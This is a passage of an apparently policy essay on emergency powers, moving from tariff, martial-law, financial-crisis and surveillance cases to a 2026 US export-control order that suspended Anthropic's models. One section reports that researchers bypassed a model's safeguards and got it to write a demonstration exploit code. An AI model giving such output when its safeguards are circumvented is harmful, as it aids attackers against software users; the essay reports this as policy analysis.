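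On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president no authority to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, that a power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

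The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or the trade deficit was a genuine emergency. Roberts wrote that the justices claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*). Judges who hesitate to question a president's judgment about trade are also unlikely to question a president's judgment that an AI model is dangerous. They could still enforce a list of permitted measures, so the list matters more than the definition of an emergency.

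The ruling also came only after the government had collected more than $130 billion in tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. An importer can hope for a refund, but a small AI company that loses its only product for a year may go out of business before it can be compensated.

Within hours of the Court's ruling, Trump imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps them at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. This more limited power had been available all along, but Trump turned to it only after the Court had taken the broader one away, which fits Ackerman's account of displacement.

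Short deadlines have also had some effect without a court. When Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, the law gave him thirty days unless Congress agreed to more. He threatened to keep control by declaring a national emergency, although Goitein notes that none of the 137 provisions would have allowed it. His control lapsed in September when the thirty days ran out. By contrast, presidents have kept the Iran emergency in force for 46 years with only a yearly renewal notice.

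### South Korea's martial law, December 2024

South Korea's constitution lets the president proclaim martial law in a war or comparable emergency that calls for military force, after the cabinet has deliberated. Under the stricter form of martial law, the government can suspend the need for warrants and restrict speech, the press and assembly. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members ask for that, according to the text hosted by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR.

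South Korean governments declared martial law more than a dozen times between 1948 and 1979, the last time after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. The country became a democracy in 1987 but kept its martial law clause. According to the German research institute GIGA (2025), the clause came close to being used during the impeachment of Park's daughter, President Park Geun-hye. Her defence minister had a military command draw up a martial law plan for suppressing protests in case the Constitutional Court restored her to office. The court removed her in 2017. After the plan came to light, the next president, Moon Jae-in, reformed the security services. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, reversed the reforms and appointed former pupils of his high school to important security posts.

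South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority that was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. According to a Reuters reconstruction of the night of 3 December 2024, most of his cabinet opposed martial law at a meeting that evening, but he declared it on television at 10:23 p.m. A military decree banned the activities of parliament and political parties and put the media under government control. By 10:50 police were blocking the gates of the National Assembly, and legislators were climbing the walls. At about 11:40 the army began landing 230 soldiers by helicopter, while another 50 came over a fence. Aides and citizens piled furniture against the doors, and some staff used fire extinguishers to hold the soldiers off.

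The Assembly convened shortly before 1 a.m. and within ten minutes voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The troops began to leave at about 1:10, and Yoon agreed to lift martial law at 4:30.

Every safeguard that operated before the declaration failed. There was no war or breakdown of order. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the English text of the Constitutional Court's verdict, records that the cabinet never really deliberated, that the ministers did not sign the declaration, and that Yoon did not notify the Assembly as required. He was clearly obliged to meet these conditions, but nobody else had the authority to stop him if he didn't.

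The vote worked because the power to demand an end to martial law belonged to the Assembly rather than to Yoon, and because it affected the soldiers carrying out his orders. They started leaving more than three hours before he conceded. Once the Assembly had voted, everyone in the building could tell that the constitution required martial law to end. Ackerman hoped for this kind of limit, one that a soldier or a judge can check by counting votes.

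The motion to end martial law still nearly failed. It needed the votes of 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, and would have fallen short if police had kept 40 more of them out. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told commanders the quorum seemed not to have been met yet and ordered them to break down the doors and drag people out. The lawmaker Park Ju-min argued in The Asia Business Daily's *If the military had entered quickly, martial law might have continued* that faster troops could have seized the building and prolonged martial law. GIGA's researchers also conclude that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

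That explanation is discouraging for anyone hoping to copy the safeguard. Yoon needed hundreds of people to act quickly against their neighbours, and enough of them delayed. An order to cut off an AI system might need only a few operators, who would not have to face a crowd. The vote also came two and a half hours after the declaration, whereas a shutdown can be finished in minutes. But operators can usually switch a model back on if a legislature overrules the order the next morning.

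Yoon's case also provides the best evidence for kindling. The Seoul High Court ruled on 4 December 2026 that he meant the drone flights he had ordered into North Korea before the declaration to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). On the court's findings, Yoon not only declared a needless emergency but also tried to cause a real one. Somebody who wanted to use an AI shutdown power could likewise provoke an incident with an AI system or let a small one grow, and requiring a real emergency would not protect against that.

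The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024. His security service blocked the first attempt to arrest him, but investigators arrested him on 15 January 2025. On 4 April all eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him. They rejected his claim that he had declared martial law only as a warning to the public. The Korean judge Eungi Hong stresses in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the justices required an actual crisis, not just a president's belief that one existed.

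In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The judge found that he had tried to seize the Assembly and establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, and in December the High Court cut another, over the drone flights, from 30 years to 23. An appeals court will rule on the insurrection case on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have asked it for the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). Future presidents will presumably take these sentences into account. But Yoon was punished only because his attempt failed, and an official who expects to succeed has less reason to fear punishment.

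South Korean legislators then tried to repair the clause. In July 2025 they barred troops and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, as International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025) reports. A stronger proposal, which failed in May 2026, would have amended the constitution so that martial law lapsed unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. Under that rule, Yoon would have needed a majority to approve martial law, whereas under the existing one he only had to keep a majority out of the building. The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* reports that amendments need 191 of 286 votes and that Yoon's old party boycotted one vote and threatened to filibuster the next. On the second anniversary of the declaration, Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, was still promising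 to revise the constitution. If a limit is this hard to add after a president has sent soldiers into parliament, legislators drafting an AI power should not count on adding limits later.

Supporters of the loaded-weapon argument can point out that South Korea's martial law clause lay unused for decades until Yoon misused it. Opponents can answer that the clause also let the Assembly end martial law by vote, and that if a president had sent in troops without invoking any law, the Assembly would have had no vote that everyone recognised as final. Nobody knows whether Yoon's commanders would have acted without a martial law declaration to cite. GIGA's account suggests that some would have done so out of loyalty, while others were reluctant even with legal cover.

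### The powers that attract no studies

Case histories can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The Korean vote shows that a legislature can stop a president within hours, and *Chadha* shows that a power can outlive its main safeguard. Historians and journalists choose dramatic cases, so they write about martial law when soldiers break the windows of a parliament and rarely about standby powers that successive governments leave unused. The Emergency Detention Act might also have been forgotten if former internees had not recognised what it was.

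Someone could correct for this selection bias by starting from a complete list of powers instead of a list of scandals. The Brennan Center has done part of this by cataloguing every statutory power that a US emergency declaration unlocks and recording when presidents invoked each one. Most discussion concerns a handful of the 137 provisions, so a simple count would probably make abuse look rare. But that count would include provisions such as rules about dumping garbage at sea alongside powers that could tempt an ambitious president. An AI shutdown power belongs in the second group, especially once millions of people get their news and advice from the systems it covers.

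Long disuse of a power is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The worked example put the chance of harmful abuse at 6 per cent in each four-year term. At that rate, a power would have a 57 per cent chance of going nine terms, or 36 years, without abuse. By 2023, South Korea had had 36 years of democratic government in which no president had declared martial law, and a president declared it in December 2024.

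## Case studies of crises met without a suitable prepared power

The prepared-capacity argument depends on what officials do when a crisis comes and no existing law suits it. Officials' responses to two American crises are well documented because courts, inspectors general and the participants examined them afterwards. In 2008 officials had no power designed for some of the largest failing financial firms. After the attacks of September 2001 they bypassed a surveillance law that had written limits.

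### The rescue of AIG

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency, takes it over, protects the depositors and sells what it can. In 2008 some of the most dangerous failures were at firms that were not banks. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment firms, and AIG was an insurance company that had also promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), who were the top lawyers at the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, explain in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* that no federal agency could take over such a firm and wind it down.

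The only tool available for these firms was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dated from 1932. It let the Fed lend to any person or company in "unusual and exigent" circumstances if at least five of its seven governors agreed and the borrower offered satisfactory security. The Fed lent about $1.5 million under it during the Depression, to borrowers who included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer, and hundreds of billions in 2008.

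The first loan went to Bear Stearns in March. Only four governors could vote, because two seats were vacant and the fifth governor was travelling. They relied on a provision, added after September 2001, that lets fewer than five governors act if they are unanimous. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers", according to Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*.

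The Fed's lawyers concluded that Lehman could not offer enough security for the loan it needed, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The next day the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return it took 79.9 per cent of AIG's stock for the Treasury's benefit and replaced the chief executive. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, call the deal a purchase in the form of a loan, although the 1932 provision authorised only loans.

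Lehman is a counterexample to the claim that unprepared governments always act. Alvarez and colleagues argue that the law left the Fed no choice. They had an interest in that answer, since the alternative is that officials chose to let Lehman fail. But AIG, unlike Lehman, did own healthy insurance businesses that it could pledge as collateral. If they are right, the lack of a suitable power led to the disorderly collapse of Lehman and an improvised takeover of AIG within two days.

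Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government over the stock on behalf of itself and other shareholders. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims decided the case, *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (2015), almost seven years after the rescue. The judge held that the Fed could lend to AIG but had no authority to demand 79.9 per cent of the company in return, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Revisiting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Takings Lawsuits*. He awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless had AIG gone bankrupt. The Federal Reserve (2015) responded that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective".

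Two years later an appeals court threw out the ruling against the government without deciding whether the terms were legal. In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that the shareholders had no standing because any such claim belonged to AIG itself. AIG's board had accepted the terms when the alternative was collapse. If officials pressed an AI company into giving up control of a model in the same way, a court might hold that only the company, not its investors, could sue.

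### A currency fund for nervous savers

Money-market funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat them almost like bank accounts because each share is meant to stay worth exactly one dollar. Lehman's bankruptcy caused losses at one large fund, and investors in all such funds became afraid. They withdrew $439 billion between 10 September and 1 October, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*.

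The Treasury had no power to insure these funds, but it controlled the Exchange Stabilization Fund, about $50 billion held mainly to steady the dollar's exchange rate. On 19 September, Bush (2008) approved using up to $50 billion of it in *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund*. The U.S. Treasury Department (2008) then offered to guarantee the share price of any eligible money-market fund that paid a fee, and the run subsided.

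The Treasury reasoned that panicked selling by the funds would hurt the economy and therefore the dollar. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020) calls the guarantee "novel and controversial" because its purpose had no direct connection with exchange rates. But the Treasury probably had the legal authority, because the law gives the Treasury secretary, with the president's approval, almost unlimited discretion over the fund, and no other official may review the secretary's decisions.

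Congress let the guarantee run and then barred the Treasury from using the fund for another one. The ban, now 12 U.S.C. § 5236, was in full force for less than twelve years. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, Congress temporarily lifted it and appropriated $500 billion to the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service. A defender of bounded powers can say the ban worked, because the Treasury needed a vote in Congress before it could repeat what it had done in 2008. But legislators may remove a limit they wrote in calm times as soon as the next crisis begins.

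### The law Congress passed in a hurry

On 19 September 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no judicial review of his decisions. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September, the stock market fell sharply, and a revised version became law on 3 October. Legislators added oversight and some court review, but they also let Paulson buy almost any security. Within weeks he was buying shares in banks instead of mortgage assets.

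Later that autumn the White House asked Congress for a separate bill to rescue the car manufacturers and failed to get it. The Treasury rescued them anyway with the bank money, arguing that a car company that lends to its customers is a "financial institution". Posner and Vermeule think this reading was defensible, since the statutory definition begins with "any institution". Even so, in under three months the administration that had asked for the power to deal with mortgages was using it to rescue car manufacturers.

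These improvisations do not clearly show the harm that the prepared-capacity argument predicts. The Fed's loans to Bear Stearns and AIG were repaid with interest. The authority to buy assets expired in October 2010, as Congress had provided. Philip Wallach, who calls the government's approach "adhocracy", agrees that officials "cobbled together authorities where they could find them", according to The New Rambler's *Crisis Lawyering*. But he observes that no strongman emerged. He objects that officials never settled on clear principles, so nobody could tell which firm the government would save next.

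### Orderly liquidation and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act replaced the improvised method with a more limited one. It barred the Fed from using section 13(3) to rescue individual failing firms. The Fed may now lend under that section only through programmes open to many borrowers, with good collateral and the Treasury's approval. Title II of the act created a procedure called orderly liquidation authority for financial companies whose collapse would endanger the whole system. The FDIC plans to use it on a large banking group as follows.

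1. The FDIC takes control of the parent company only.
2. It moves the parent's subsidiaries, including its bank, into a new "bridge" company with enough money to stay open.
3. The old parent's shareholders and creditors absorb the losses.
4. New managers take over, from a roster of executives whom the FDIC has already trained.
5. The Treasury can lend money for the process, and large financial firms must cover whatever the FDIC can't repay from the failed company.

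Bankruptcy remains the first option for a failing financial firm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Orderly Liquidation Authority*. The prepared capacity also includes requirements that the biggest banks file plans for their own failure and keep a reserve of debt and equity to absorb the losses.

A bounded power can also be harsher than an improvised one. AIG's shareholders kept a fifth of their company in 2008, whereas under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act they would have been the first to bear losses. The advantage of a bounded power is that investors know the terms beforehand and the same terms apply to everyone.

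The next big test came in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed after a run by its depositors. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic in May. The FDIC did not use Title II for any of them. In the FDIC podcast *Why You Should Care About Title II* (2024), two agency officials explain that Title II is for companies with a great deal of business outside their banks. These three had nearly all their operations inside the bank, so the FDIC's older bank-failure powers were enough.

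Regulators went further than they would in an ordinary bank closure. They invoked an exception in the banking law for risks to the whole system and protected every deposit at SVB and Signature, including those above the insured limit of $250,000. The Fed opened a new lending programme and made it available to banks in general, as Dodd-Frank requires. Officials therefore stayed within powers that Congress had written for bank failures and did not need to stretch the purpose of a currency fund. That is a point in favour of displacement, though the older law made this possible, not the tool Congress designed after 2008.

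Nobody had yet used Title II when the FDIC officials spoke in July 2024, so they could not cite a case in which it had replaced other measures. The nearest foreign case suggests that it might not. Switzerland had a similar bounded power, designed for large banks like Credit Suisse, and according to FDIC official Ryan Tetrick, the Swiss authorities could have used it when that bank was failing in 2023. They instead arranged a government-assisted merger with another Swiss bank, which exposed taxpayers to losses for a time.

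### Surveillance after September 2001

The surveillance case is harder for the prepared-capacity argument because the bounded power already existed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 authorised and regulated electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. It required the government to apply to a special court that meets in secret. In an emergency the Attorney General could begin surveillance and apply afterwards, and after a declaration of war the government could conduct surveillance without court orders for 15 days.

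Days after the 11 September attacks, the White House asked Michael Hayden, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), whether his agency could do more. Hayden replied that it could not within its existing authorities. He then listed what would be useful if he had more authority, and his list became the basis of a secret programme, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the Inspectors General of DOJ, DOD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. From October 2001 the NSA intercepted calls and messages into and out of the United States without court orders when it had reason to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The programme also included other activities that the government kept classified.

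President Bush had to renew his surveillance orders about every 45 days, and each renewal rested on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. The CIA prepared these memoranda until May 2003, when a new counterterrorism centre took over. At first the analysts did not know what the memoranda were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, which recommended the surveillance. If a draft contained too little threat information, CIA lawyers asked for more. No CIA director ever declined to sign. The president renewed the programme for more than five years, so the expiry dates did little to restrain the executive, which judged its own renewals.

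The legal justification came from one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo. He wrote that if FISA were the only lawful way to conduct such surveillance, it would unconstitutionally restrict the president. His opinion did not mention the act's 15-day wartime provision, which suggests that Congress meant the act to apply in war. It also did not discuss the steel seizure case, in which Justice Jackson explained why a president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute.

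Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first order on the day he learned of the programme, though the law did not require his signature. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said the signature mattered because the NSA was doing something new and the private companies that cooperated needed to know the Attorney General had approved. Legal cover therefore mattered to the people who carried out the orders, as Ackerman's theory of channelling assumes. But the executive could supply that cover itself, in secret, so it did not need the statute.

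In late 2003 new lawyers at the Justice Department found Yoo's analysis badly flawed. In March 2004 Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to see Ashcroft in intensive care and asked him to sign a renewal of the programme, but he refused. Bush renewed it without the department's approval. The deputy attorney general and the director of the FBI, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and Mueller's draft letter cited "the plain language of the FISA statute". Within a week Bush agreed to drop the activities the lawyers thought had no legal support.

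FISA had not displaced the secret programme, but it gave the objectors a definite rule to cite. Without it, the lawyers would have had only the general words of the Constitution. The act helped because Congress had made surveillance outside the law a crime. A limited power that merely existed alongside older, looser ones would not help objectors in the same way.

The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and the special court began to authorise the interceptions in January 2007. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one in 2008. As with Executive Order 9066, Congress backed the improvised power, but this time it also expanded that power. The 2008 law gave the government broader authority over international communications than Bush's secret orders had claimed.

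### Whether the 1978 act was too old and too slow

Supporters of the programme say that FISA was no longer a suitable power, so the case is not a fair test of displacement. CIA officials complained of heavy paperwork, approvals at the highest level and a court that did not always act in time. Hayden and others added that Congress had not updated the act for new communications technology. A page released by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2016) shows that Yoo objected more specifically that an application had to describe the "places" or "facilities" the target would use, and that the programme was hard to fit into that form.

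This reply has some force. A law that requires officials to name the telephone line in advance is awkward when they don't know which line their targets will use next. The special court eventually found a way to authorise the interceptions, but bringing them under its authority took about two years.

FISA's slowness does not explain why the administration kept the problem from Congress. The Patriot Act, which amended FISA, became law on 26 October 2001, the month the programme began. Congress was willing to loosen FISA, but the administration did not ask it to authorise the programme. FISA's slowness also matters less if the programme's results were modest. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the programme's information generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, although Hayden and other officials valued it highly.

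### When officials use the narrower power

Officials are more likely to use a bounded power if it is fast enough, suits the crisis, and burdens them less than bypassing it would. The following comparison covers the cases where a bounded power already existed.

| Bounded power | Fast enough? | Suited the crisis? | Cost of going around it | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC's bank-failure powers, SVB | Yes | Yes | High, since the FDIC used them routinely | Used the power |
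| Swiss procedure, Credit Suisse | Apparently | Apparently | Low, since a merger was available | Arranged a merger |
| FISA, after September 2001 | Disputed | In part | Low while the programme was secret | Went around it |

The Credit Suisse case suggests that the difficulty of using a power can outweigh the other two conditions. For an official, that difficulty includes legal risk, public anger and having to persuade subordinates. Posner and Vermeule compare these same two American crises and think politics explains most of the difference in how Bush acted. They reject the explanation that the law was different. After September 2001 Bush was popular and trusted, and he claimed power to override statutes. By 2008 he had lost that popularity and trust, and he asked Congress for authority. If Posner and Vermeule are right, a popular president can get away with ignoring a bounded AI power, however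 well legislators have designed it.

They may undervalue the law a little. Lawyers' objections forced a popular president to change his programme in 2004, and the Fed's lawyers treated the security requirement as binding in Lehman's case. Legislators can also make improvising harder by closing off other legal options, as Dodd-Frank did with single-firm rescues. Trump turned to the capped tariff power only after the Supreme Court took away the uncapped one. An AI statute that left export controls and emergency economic powers available would give officials no such reason to use it, and they had already used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

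Closing other routes to emergency action is dangerous if the new power turns out not to suit the crisis. Alvarez and colleagues criticize Dodd-Frank on these grounds, arguing that emergency powers should be broad and ready beforehand because financial crises always differ from the last one, and that Congress has taken away tools that stopped the panic in 2008. History supports their claim that crises differ. Congress designed the FDIC's powers after runs on ordinary banks, but the 2008 crisis came from firms that were not banks. It then designed Title II for those firms, but the 2023 crisis was a run on ordinary banks. However, a broad power that suits every crisis is also the kind that a hostile successor would find most useful.

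None of these cases can show what would have happened under a different law. In a paper on Lehman, the FDIC describes how it could have used orderly liquidation in 2008. But the agency was writing with hindsight and wanted people to trust the power, and officials in 2008 might have preferred a rescue, as the Swiss did. Nobody knows how far Bush would have gone without FISA, either. The surveillance might have been wider, or Congress might have written rules for it sooner. The government also kept making ordinary applications to the FISA court after 2001, and these uses of the bounded power attracted no attention.

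A power must also remain suited to its purpose, and AI systems change faster than banks or telephone networks. The 2008 surveillance law has expiry dates that force Congress to reconsider it. In April 2026, Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one (Michigan Public, 2026). Hours before the main provision expired, Congress extended it only until 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). An AI power with similar expiry dates could lapse because legislators disagree about its terms, leaving officials without it in the next crisis.

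## How the US government used existing powers against AI models in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous AI model, and the department used export-control law. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had never before enforced that law to control access to an AI model. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days after issuing it.

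Anthropic was already suing the administration at the time. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a national security risk after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. Both sides of the dispute over preparing emergency powers can therefore cite the June order.

### A voluntary testing scheme, ten days earlier

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing the most advanced models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it, for classified tests of its cyberattack capabilities. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation. Three agencies shared responsibility for the tests, and one of them, the Cybersecurity and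 Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump. The Commerce Department had only a consultative role.

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the tests, so no process could exist before August. He also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

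Three days later the administration released NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security. It directs the national security agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. Pentagon officials had worried that Anthropic could do this. Read strictly, the clause would stop a company from keeping the kind of off switch for military systems that a shutdown law would require, unless the government had approved it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later Washington made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum forbids any vendor to do to the United States. Some of those allies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

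### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. He told the company that it needed a licence "until further notice" before letting any foreign national anywhere use either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Spencer Fane reported that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers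 needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day. The company obeyed the directive but disagreed with it and complained that Lutnick had given no specifics.

Lutnick could move this fast because he used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, sends these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. They take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters also skip the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application needs, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce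 Department could therefore withdraw a commercial product worldwide without consulting anyone outside it.

The legal basis became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Officials feared that such services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026).

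Neither Anthropic nor its customers got a hearing, and no published standard defined which capabilities are too dangerous for foreigners to use. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order. The text of a bounded power would have contained most of those answers.

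### What the bypass amounted to

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones of its own and a Chinese model, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80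 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that, according to Spencer Fane, called the threat overstated.

Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so. But outsiders can easily check its claim about other models, and if the claim is true, the order kept very little from foreign intelligence services, which could have used those models instead. Kessler told the House committee that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. When legislators pressed him about the evaluation, he said such work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

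Lutnick still had some reason for caution. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company also expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass that would unlock a wide range of those abilities. An official with a report of a small hole in the safeguards could reasonably have worried about a bigger one. That worry would justify a short pause for testing, but it hardly explains why officials singled out foreign nationals, since an American criminal could use the same hole.

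If Anthropic is right, the June order counts as a needless emergency in the worked example, one of the harms of having a power available. On Sacks's account, the emergency was real but modest, and the government contained it with a slow and clumsy tool.

### How the order ended

The government and Anthropic negotiated for two weeks. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

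Lutnick's final letter lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

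To secure Fable's release, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but stops a larger number of harmless requests from programmers. It promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to provide staff to help with testing. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

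The episode also changed the voluntary scheme of 2 June. A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward, and he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An invitation to submit a model for testing is hard to refuse when another government office can force the model's withdrawal. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers. The export power now affects companies that have never received a letter, just as Cole's index of people to detain did damage although no president ever invoked the detention act behind it.

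### Whether export law covered the models

Most of the legal criticism concerns the word "export". People use Fable 5 over the internet, and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, never leave the servers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked authority over remote use.

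The Commerce Department could answer that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the export rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

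Rozenshtein was more sympathetic when he wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

The scope of the order is harder to defend. The regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in a short list of countries, but he applied it to all foreign nationals, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown calls a requirement that broad unprecedented. The four members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves public notice and consultation between agencies.

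No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane's lawyers represented Legion, which may influence the firm's view. In Jackson's terms, the June order remained an incident because no judge found it lawful. But no judge found it unlawful either, and Kessler's warning to other companies suggests that officials think they can use the method again.

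### The Pentagon's designation in court

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached the courts, so it shows how limits on government power hold up when a company challenges the government there. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its contractual restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

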